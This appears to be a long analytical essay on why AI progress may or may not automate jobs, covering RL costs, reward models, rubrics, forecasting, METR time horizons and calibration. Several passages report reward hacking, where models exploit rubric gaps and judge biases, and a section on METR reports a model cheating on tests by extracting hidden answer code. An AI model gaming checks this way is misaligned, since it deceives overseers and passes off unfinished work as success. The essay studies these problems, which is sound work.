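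Programmers' experience suggests that adoption can be very fast when these obstacles are small. Karpathy could change his own way of working without anyone's approval, run the code to see whether it worked, and remain responsible for the result. A hospital's finance department can't do these things as easily. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania asks why growth and job losses haven't followed the rapid improvement in models. Either slow institutions or models that can't do whole jobs would explain this.

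The Remote Labor Index helps separate these explanations because it leaves out most of the workplace. The agent gets the files, nobody has to change a procedure, and there are no meetings. The best model still falls short of the professional on most projects, so much of the shortfall comes from the models, at least for the visual work that dominates the Index. If the automation rate passed 90% while freelancers kept most of their clients, the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe would become the more likely explanation.

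A new company could provide another test if its founders kept every record in one place, gave agents full access and had a person sign the accounts. If the agents still couldn't close the books without an accountant redoing the work, slow organisational change wouldn't explain the failure. If large, established companies handed most of their accounting to agents within a year or two of getting a system that worked, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been wrong about how slowly institutions change.

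### The rising price of reinforcement learning

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, makes an economic argument that doesn't depend on LLMs lacking any particular ability. He thinks the current method of improving them will become too expensive. A network that learns to predict text gets feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model may write tens of thousands of tokens and then find out only whether it succeeded. If its chance of success is *p*, the result carries this many bits of information:

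−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A pass-or-fail result provides an average of 1 bit of information when the probability of success, *p*, is 0.5, and about 0.01 bits when *p* is one in a thousand. Ord estimated that moving from text prediction to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can gain per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The problem gets worse as tasks get longer, since a week-long project may still end in a single pass or fail.

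However, some bits are more valuable than others. Much of the information in text is about which of two similar words a writer happened to choose, while one bit from a completed task may show that a whole plan works. Developers can also give partial credit, as the graders did in Benchek and colleagues' accounting test.

Ord estimates that reinforcement learning needs a millionfold increase in computation to produce one generation of progress, the figure that Patel quoted in his December essay. He treats one generation as the gain from a hundredfold increase in training computation, roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. He assumes that getting the same gain from longer reasoning takes about 1,000 times as much computation each time someone uses the model. He inferred from OpenAI's charts for its o1 and o3 models that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases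 as longer reasoning does for the same gain, so three tenfold increases become six.

That would have been feasible when reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. But xAI reportedly used about as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on text prediction. Ord calculates that increasing that computation another million-fold would take a million data centres of the size xAI used and five years of the world's electricity production.

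The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If reinforcement learning needs only one and a half times as many tenfold increases as longer reasoning, the factor falls from a million to about 32,000. If longer reasoning needs 100 times as much computation instead of 1,000, it falls to 10,000. Either increase in computation would still be expensive. The charts also came from one company's early reasoning models, and Ord's calculation holds the training method fixed. Models improved greatly on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath in the year after he wrote, without anything like a millionfold increase in computation. METR likewise found that faster growth in training computation didn't explain Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. Better methods and data seem to have made up for much of the inefficiency, at least on problems that software can check.

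Ord also worries about the cost of using the models. Reinforcement learning helps partly by teaching a model to reason for longer, and customers then pay for the extra reasoning on every task. Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the cost of running models is falling. Suppose an agent needs $1,000 of computation for a task that a person does for $200. If the price of the same performance halves every six months, the agent becomes cheaper than the person after about 14 months.

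Running costs don't currently appear to be the main obstacle. The Remote Labor Index tests allowed agents at most $150 for work that typically takes a professional several days, and a bigger budget helped only some models in the accounting test. Falling prices are therefore a good answer to the worry that employers won't be able to afford what models can already do, but a weaker one to Ord's argument about training, because making today's abilities cheaper to use doesn't make the next ability cheap to develop. According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before.

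A lab could test Ord's estimate by publishing the same kind of charts for a 2026 model, with the training method unchanged. If a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised scores about as much as a tenfold increase in reasoning, his factor of a million would fall to a thousand. Rising benchmark scores alone can't show whether he is right, because outsiders don't know how much of the improvement came from extra computation rather than better methods or data.

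## Work whose results are hard to check

Ord's estimates concern training in which software can check whether an attempt succeeded, but much paid work can't be checked this way. AISI listed hard-to-verify tasks among the limitations of 2025's models. Developers have tried several substitutes for the automatic check. These improve models, but a model can often learn to satisfy the substitute without doing better work.

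### One round of training on a program

Suppose a billing program charges some customers twice, and a developer wants to train a model to fix such bugs. She needs the faulty code and some tests that the model can't see. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes two kinds of tests. Some fail on the faulty code and should pass after the repair. Others already pass and should still pass afterward, which catches repairs that break something else.

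A model might make 32 attempts at a coding problem, each in its own copy of the code. Software runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 to every attempt that passes them all and 0 to the rest. If 8 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. A common method subtracts this average from each reward, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training then makes the successes more probable and the failures less probable. If all 32 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

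Automatic checks can be wrong. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) notes that a buggy program can pass a limited set of tests, and that a correct one can fail because of its formatting. Developers also choose problems that suit the checker. The mathematics training set in *GlyphBench* (2026) contains only hard problems with a single numerical answer. It leaves out problems that are ambiguous, proof-based or in several parts, although a lot of office work is ambiguous and has several parts.

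### The same round on a market-entry plan

Suppose a maker of kitchen equipment asks a language model how to enter the Polish market, and the model writes 32 plans. The plans include some for using a local distributor, others for selling online, and one for staying out of Poland. Software can check that each budget adds up, but it can't tell which plan is best. The company can adopt only one, and it may take three years to find out how well that plan worked.

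That delay alone would rule out the usual kind of training. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for 60 rounds in about three hours. If each round took three years, the same training would take 180 years.

Even a developer willing to wait for results would have trouble telling what caused them. If sales disappoint, the plan may have been bad, a competitor may have cut its prices, or the złoty may have fallen. The company can't try another plan under the same conditions, so it gets only one result, compared with 32 for the programming problem.

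Some of the plan is also a matter of taste. Two experienced marketers may disagree about a brand name without either being wrong.

The developer could ask experts to judge the plans straight away, but that would be very expensive. Yin and colleagues used 1,024 responses in each of 60 rounds, or 61,440 in total. An expert who spent half an hour on each response would need about 15 years of full-time work.

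Few tasks have all four problems. Readers can judge a short story at once, though they may disagree about it. An election forecast can't be checked for months, but then everyone knows whether it was right. A medical question often has a correct answer, but recognising it takes a doctor, whose time is expensive. A substitute that works for one of these may therefore not help much with the others, or with the Polish plan.

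### Reward models

A reward model is a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that each answer gets a score *r* such that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

When a reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first. If the first answer scores 2 points higher, the predicted chance is about 88%. Developers then train the main model to produce answers with high scores. They often subtract a penalty from the score for moving too far from the main model's original behaviour, because the reward model may be unreliable on answers unlike those people compared.

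If people tended to choose longer answers, the reward model will give higher scores for length, and the main model can raise its score by padding. People may also lack the knowledge to judge the answers. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out that the preferences of non-experts can't show that work is of expert quality. Most people could say which of two plans for Poland sounds more convincing, but not which one underestimates the cost of distribution.

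Yin and colleagues trained a language model on chat requests with a reward model. The training made its answers longer and raised its win rate on a conversation benchmark from 26.5% to 79.4%. When the benchmark discounted length and formatting, the trained model still won 77.0% of the time, so padding doesn't seem to explain much of the gain. But another language model judged the answers, and it may share other biases with the reward model.

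### Written rubrics

A rubric divides quality into weighted criteria, and a judge, usually another language model, checks whether an answer meets each one. Criteria have positive weights if the answer should meet them and negative weights if it shouldn't. Ignoring minus signs, the reward is the weight of the positive criteria the answer meets plus the weight of the negative ones it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Suppose a rubric for the Polish plan gives 2 for naming the main competitors, 3 for estimating delivery costs and −5 for proposing something illegal. A legal plan that names the competitors but omits the delivery costs scores (2 + 5)/10 = 0.7.

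A model graded only on whether its report names competitors would get the same credit for a bare list as for a sharp analysis. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much such gaps in a rubric matter. They trained a small model on medical questions, with a fairly accurate model as the judge, then asked three leading models to compare its answers with those it gave before training. The three preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't.

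On a seven-point scale, the answers had gained about 1 point for completeness, but lost almost 3 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. Around 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something. This is probably hard to avoid, because a rubric's author can list the facts an answer should mention but can't list every way in which it might ramble or mislead. (The verdict that the answers got worse comes from models too, although the same models' judgements on single criteria roughly matched those of human experts.)

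*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes ignoring a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model can't rely on one template that satisfies every criterion. This should reduce the reward for some tricks, but it can't penalise faults that the full rubric doesn't cover.

### Models judging models

The judge can also misapply a good rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the training with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of the model's newly earned rubric credits that all three stronger judges rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the better one.

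Over a third of the wrongly given credits were for answers that met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. On a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weak judge did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, even though its training reward kept rising.

Models can exploit a judge's biases as well as its oversights. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the known tricks. It also introduces a testbed in which researchers plant a bias in the judge and study how the model learns to exploit it.

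A better judge clearly helps, though it costs more to run. For work like the Polish plan, it isn't clear where a developer would get one, because the judge would have to recognise a good strategy, which is much of the ability the training is meant to produce.

### Resolved forecasts

Developers can avoid relying on opinions by training models on forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known. The model gives a probability *p* that an event will happen, and *y* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses the reward −(*p* − *y*)², the negative of what forecasters call the Brier score. This reward favours honest probabilities. If an event has a 70% chance, a model that says 70% loses 0.21 on average, while one that says 100% loses 0.30.

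Developers can train models to forecast without waiting for new events by using old questions and hiding everything published later. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On 265 test questions, its small model scored 0.254, nearly the same as Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 (lower is better), at about 5% of the cost. If these scores follow the formula above, answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, slightly better than either model. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes training on live questions instead, and the model's accuracy generally improved over eight consecutive days.

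A model can't gain points through flattery when its forecasts are scored against real events, but it can still find poor ways to score well. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that the Brier score alone gave a model little incentive to attempt hard questions, because a cautious non-answer is barely penalized. With an extra reward for being correct, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns of the opposite fault, in which long training pushes predictions towards 0% or 100% without proper research to support them.

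Copying is harder to prevent. Some questions in ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people, show the forecaster a current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the benchmark's forecasters did worse than that price, and that none clearly beat it after allowing for the number tested. A model could therefore get a respectable score on these questions by repeating the price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by the company Vaticinus Research, reports that two years of scaling added almost nothing to what the price already showed.

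Testing models on old questions avoids the delay, but it doesn't help with causation. We can eventually check a forecast that the company will have 5% of the Polish market by 2029, but we can't check what another plan would have achieved. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that models did significantly worse on questions of the form "if we do X, how likely is Y?" Experts there thought models were still behind the best people on such questions.

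### What carries over from mathematics and code

Developers wouldn't need a good substitute if training on checkable work also improved judgement elsewhere. Yin and colleagues tested something close to this by training copies of one small model on the same number of prompts, changing only the kind of prompt and the reward. They then tested each copy on mathematics and open-ended conversation.

| Training | Mathematics (% correct) | Conversation (% of comparisons won) |
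|---|---|---|
| None of these | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Questions from many fields, automatic check | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics improved conversation a bit under half as much as training on conversation did. Another model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored only 30.3%, so adding more of them doesn't seem to close the gap. Oddly, training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did.

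The carry-over may be smaller than it looks. The model had not previously been trained to follow instructions, so some of the improvement probably came from learning to give a proper answer. The result also may not extend to the leading models, which are far larger, or to choosing a strategy, which is very different from chatting well.

Even between checkable subjects, training in one doesn't reliably help with another. Mathematics training raised Yin and colleagues' model from 58.5% to 82.9% on a programming test, but *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that it helped with puzzles and often made programming worse. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer*, training on 1,700 programming tasks improved a much stronger model by 4.7 to 20 percentage points on six other programming benchmarks, but the habits that changed were ones the training had rewarded. A strategist also needs habits that no test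 suite rewards, such as noticing that the client has asked the wrong question.

None of these experiments tested decisions with long-term consequences, so it is still unknown whether skill carries over to that kind of judgement. The evidence so far suggests that some of it does, but that developers shouldn't assume the rest will.

### Forecasting and persuasion

The most impressive results of 2026 outside mathematics and code came from forecasting and persuasion. On 5 September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. These systems mostly rely on general-purpose language models, so much of their forecasting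 ability came without special training. That ability could have come from the text the models were trained on as easily as from their training in mathematics.

The people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the best forecasters, and its questions extend only about four months ahead. Earlier in the year, Metaculus, which runs the Cup, made a stricter comparison between a team of leading bots and ten professional forecasters. On 99 questions, the bots scored −1.25 against the professionals, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. A score of 0 means equal performance, and the margin of error for the newer score included 0. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

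In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made a similar claim about superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair.

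The bots may not win because of better judgement. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen says that AI's judgement is generally worse than people's. He says its great advantage is that it can do a week of his research in half an hour, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Developers can also give a bot only the information available at some past date, change its instructions and run it again as often as they like, which the kitchen-equipment company can't do with its decision about Poland.

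Persuasion can be measured, though it looks more like a matter of taste. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation about it. AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and talking to a professional canvasser raised them by about 7 pence.

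When the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage seems to come mostly from making more claims, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. The AI's effect also faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

Forecasting and persuasion both have outcomes that anyone can measure. A forecast can be checked against what happens, and a persuasion researcher can compare ratings within minutes and use a control group to find out what caused the change. Success in these fields is good evidence that models can do well outside mathematics and code, but weaker evidence about work where no such measurement exists.

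The persuasion results also suggest that ordinary people would be poor judges. Participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up when more of its claims were false. A model rewarded for such people's approval could learn to make more and more claims, roughly as Mahmoud and colleagues' model did under its rubric.

### Has an AI won an essay prize?

AISI suggested that official wins in contests that software can't grade, such as some essay prizes, would be evidence of progress. Several literary prizes in 2026 may have gone to AI-written work. In May, a story that had beaten 7,806 others became a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, according to New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026). Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, rated it 100% AI-generated. UnHerd's *Invasion of the literary bots* (2026) reports that Pangram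 gave three of the winning stories scores of 92% or more. The organisers said that all the shortlisted writers had denied using AI, but ArtsHub's *AI might have just won a literary prize* reports that the organisers admitted the truth may never come out.

In October the same thing happened to the winner of the Caine Prize for African Writing. The author's agency says the work is his own, and the organisers were still investigating when The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Fall of Award-Winning Literature* came out in November. Pangram rated all 25 previous winners as human, so it doesn't seem to mistake literary prose in general for machine writing.

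In contests that allow AI, it is easier to tell how the winners used it, but they used it less. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* reports that three of the four winners in the general division of Japan's 2026 Hoshi award used AI in some way, though the top winner apparently used it only to name a fictional disease. *AI entries stripped of contest prizes as organizers improve screening* (Li, 2026) reports that organisers in China confirmed that AI had made a photograph that won first prize in one local contest and a piece of calligraphy that won second prize in another, and disqualified both.

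On a strict reading, AISI's indicator has not been met, because none of the 2026 entries both kept its prize and is generally agreed to have been written entirely by a model. On a looser reading, it was met years before AISI proposed it. In 2021, a collection of poems by GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards, won a Slovak prize for the year's best original book of poetry. Two people had trained the model on Slovak literature, then chosen and lightly edited the poems.

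GPT-2 couldn't have done anyone's job, so a prize of this kind is weak evidence about automation. A more useful contest would openly allow AI entries, set many different briefs, and accept only each system's first response to each brief, so that no one could pick the best. Expert judges would compare these entries with professionals' work without knowing which was which.

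## Long tasks and reliability

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, even when software can check every result. Suppose closing a company's books takes 100 steps, all of which have to be right. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the whole close right about 37% of the time (0.99^100). An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time succeeds about 90% of the time. Somebody who watched both agents for a few steps probably wouldn't notice a difference.

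Self-correction can make an agent much more reliable. If the first agent finds and repairs nine in ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, so it too succeeds about 90% of the time. Some errors are easy to find, such as one that stops a ledger from balancing. But a ledger can still balance when an invoice is recorded in the wrong month, and the agent may then base the rest of the accounts on that mistake.

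For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR read the records of dozens of failed attempts. They found that newer models were much better than an early GPT-4 at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating the action that had failed. The newer models still seemed to struggle when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

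To compare tasks that have little in common, METR measures how long each takes a skilled person. It pays professionals with about five years' relevant experience to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. The agent then attempts each task six times, and software scores the attempts. Most of the tasks involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity.

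METR fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the human time, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. The 80% horizon, where the formula gives 0.8, is *h* × 4^(−1/*β*), which is a quarter of *h* if *β* is 1.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

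METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. By the same logic, processing a stack of unrelated invoices is a short task repeated many times, while a month-end close is one long task because a mistake in one account can affect several others.

### A constant risk of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that success falls with task length because an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The success rate then decays exponentially, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task. This would make sense if long tasks were chains of small ones and agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. Ord found that this model fitted METR's early data about as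 well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter.

With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, which implies an 80% horizon of at least about 5 hours. *Current Limitations of LLMs* reports a measured value of about 3 hours, while Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports 4. Because 16 hours is a lower bound, the true 50% horizon may be higher, which would widen the gap between prediction and measurement. A constant failure rate would match an 80% horizon of 3 hours only if the 50% horizon were about 9 hours.

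The gap matters more for work that has to be dependable. The table below compares Ord's model with a METR-style curve. Both have a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and the METR-style curve also has an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

| Success rate required | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, METR-type curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours | 3 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
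| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 14 seconds |

The last rows are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The METR-type curve gives long tasks a higher chance of success than a constant rate does, at 36% rather than 25% for a 32-hour task.

Tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, so the curve can't support the conclusion that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has survived the first few hours. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows this, and reports that Ord drew that conclusion in 2026.

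Suppose half of all tasks are hard for a model, with a half-life of 2 hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 50 hours. The average success rate is 45% on 10-hour tasks and 38% on 20-hour tasks. If the failure rate were constant across all tasks, the success rate would have fallen to 20% on 20-hour tasks. The average falls slowly because nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks, even though the model's risk of failure never drops during a task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

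Repeated attempts help distinguish these explanations. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of cases a model either succeeded on all its attempts at a METR task or failed on all of them, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Tasks of similar length therefore seem to vary a lot in difficulty. After accounting for this variation, Zhao found no clear evidence for any model that the risk of failure falls during a task. On METR's older task set, the risk seemed to rise for five leading models, but on the newer set the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. The tests also rest on assumptions that the data can't confirm.

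The mismatch most likely arises because the time a task takes a human is only a rough guide to how difficult it is for a model. Mythos can easily do some tasks that take people three hours but can't do others. This is no reason to supervise an agent less closely on its second day on a task than on its first.

People's success also falls more slowly as tasks get longer than it would at a constant failure rate. In METR's data, the human contractors succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would succeed about 6% of the time at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggests that people may be better at fixing earlier mistakes, though a mixture of strong and weak contractors would produce the same pattern.

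### Faster doubling and too few long tasks

AISI's forecast of month-long tasks by 2030 assumed that horizons would keep doubling every seven months. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. The doubling time was still 196 days when measured from 2019, but 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

Some of the apparent acceleration came from the new tasks. On the old set, the doubling time for horizons since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models hadn't changed.

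The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written after that update, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' computation. The slowdown hadn't appeared by November, when METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months (also about tenfold a year) and that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

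A working month is a little over four weeks, or about two more doublings. If the Astra figure refers to 50% success, the trend would reach month-long tasks in spring 2027. Even if the doubling time returned to seven months, it would reach them in late 2027. AISI's date therefore looks about two or three years too late, at least for tasks like METR's.

The latest figures, however, are much less certain than the trend line suggests. METR can only estimate a model's horizon if the model fails enough of the harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR's estimate of 12 hours had a range of 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) argues that this makes it impossible to tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. By the time METR tested Mythos, it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable,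 because only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Paying several engineers for a week each to produce one data point is expensive, but an error of a factor of two in those estimates would move the top of the chart by one doubling.

### Counting the cheats

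In June, METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, its intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

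Sol's 50% horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which Sol cheated. The lowest figure probably comes from counting those runs as failures, the highest from counting them as successes, and the middle one from leaving them out. The range is wide because the set has few long tasks. If a handful of them change from failures to successes, the fitted curve drops to 50% only at lengths far beyond those METR tested, and the horizon becomes an extrapolation.

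None of these scoring rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating run as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might also have solved the task honestly, but counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. METR considers none of the figures a reliable measure of Sol's abilities, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR did conclude that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models.

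For an employer, cheating is worse than ordinary failure because it can look like success. An agent that has to balance a set of accounts could invent an entry to make them balance. The accounts would then pass the software check, and the accountant would have less reason to look at them. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's behaviour was so obvious, because more serious problems would probably be noticed too. It would worry more about a future model that seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

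### Horizons on real work

METR deliberately uses tidy tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that they reveal almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the agent rarely has to manage a scarce resource, never deals with another agent, and its mistakes seldom have consequences. He also objects that the human completion times come from a small sample of METR's peers. METR largely accepts the first point. It says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

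METR's contractors are also new to each project, so its task times are closer to a freelancer's than to an experienced employee's. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. At that speed, a task that METR counts as eight hours long might take the employee who normally does it less than an hour.

OpenAI has measured how often its agents succeed on tasks from its own researchers. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. This puts the 50% horizon at about two or three hours, a small fraction of the working-week horizon reported for Astra on METR's tasks. Success also depended on the kind of work, with agents succeeding on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but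 only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

Naam calculates that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than in forecasts based on METR's trend.

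The gap in level is hard to dispute, and a faster employee explains only part of it. His case for slow growth is weaker at lower success rates. In October, OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the task length they could manage at the March success rate more than doubled in seven months. Agents' performance on real work seems to be following their performance on METR's tasks, but far behind it and with slower improvement at high success rates.

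Outside software, METR has found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so no single number can describe the length of tasks AI can complete.

METR has also started to test judgement. In September, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments. For the November update, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports some progress, with METR rating newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly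 below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz doubts that anyone will easily establish a trend for work this hard to verify.

### Confident errors

A worker who makes mistakes is much easier to employ if she knows when she is unsure. Suppose one agent codes 1,000 invoices and gets 100 wrong, but all its errors are among 150 it marked as doubtful. A second agent gets only 50 wrong but marks none as doubtful. An accountant can fix the first agent's work by checking 150 invoices, but has to check all 1,000 to fix the second's.

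The second agent is badly calibrated. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the statements it is 80% sure of are true. AISI thinks current models often lack this awareness of what they know. The best-known symptom is hallucination, such as citing a court case that never happened.

Training on text makes some errors hard to avoid. A network can learn a spelling rule from millions of examples, but if a person's birthday appears only once in its training text, it may learn little more than that a date belongs there. When someone asks for the birthday, a plausible date is the most natural continuation.

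Later training often teaches the model to guess, though it could teach the model to admit ignorance. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers creates the same incentive. So do leaderboards that report only the percentage correct, because developers want to do well on them.

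Kalai and colleagues made this argument in "Why Language Models Hallucinate", which OpenAI published in September 2025. In their example, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong on a test of short factual questions, and almost never declined to answer. A small version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini had a slightly higher percentage correct, but it made almost three times as many errors.

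The obvious remedy is to penalise wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses *c* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only when it is at least 75% sure. Penalties are easy to apply to a factual quiz but harder to apply to a 20-page report, which may contain hundreds of claims. Graders could also still prefer the more confident-sounding version.

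Forecasting gives a more recent measure of calibration. A calibrated forecaster with any useful knowledge should clearly beat the Brier score of someone who always answers 50%, but Claude Opus 4.5 didn't in Afifi and colleagues' test. The leading bots did come close to the professionals on Metaculus, where the scoring penalizes overconfidence. Developers can apparently get decent calibration from a system built for forecasting, at least when they combine several forecasts, but an office agent may not flag the invoices it is unsure about.

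### When supervision can stop

An agent can save time without being very reliable if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task takes a professional 8 hours, checking the agent's attempt takes 1 hour, and she does the whole task herself whenever the attempt fails. At 50% success she spends an average of 5 hours per task, and at 90% only 1.8. At 99% she spends 1.08 hours, nearly all of it on checking. If checking took 4 hours, as it might for a legal argument with many citations, the agent would save her no time at 50%. *Current Limitations of LLMs* similarly argues that human checking becomes the bottleneck at such success rates.

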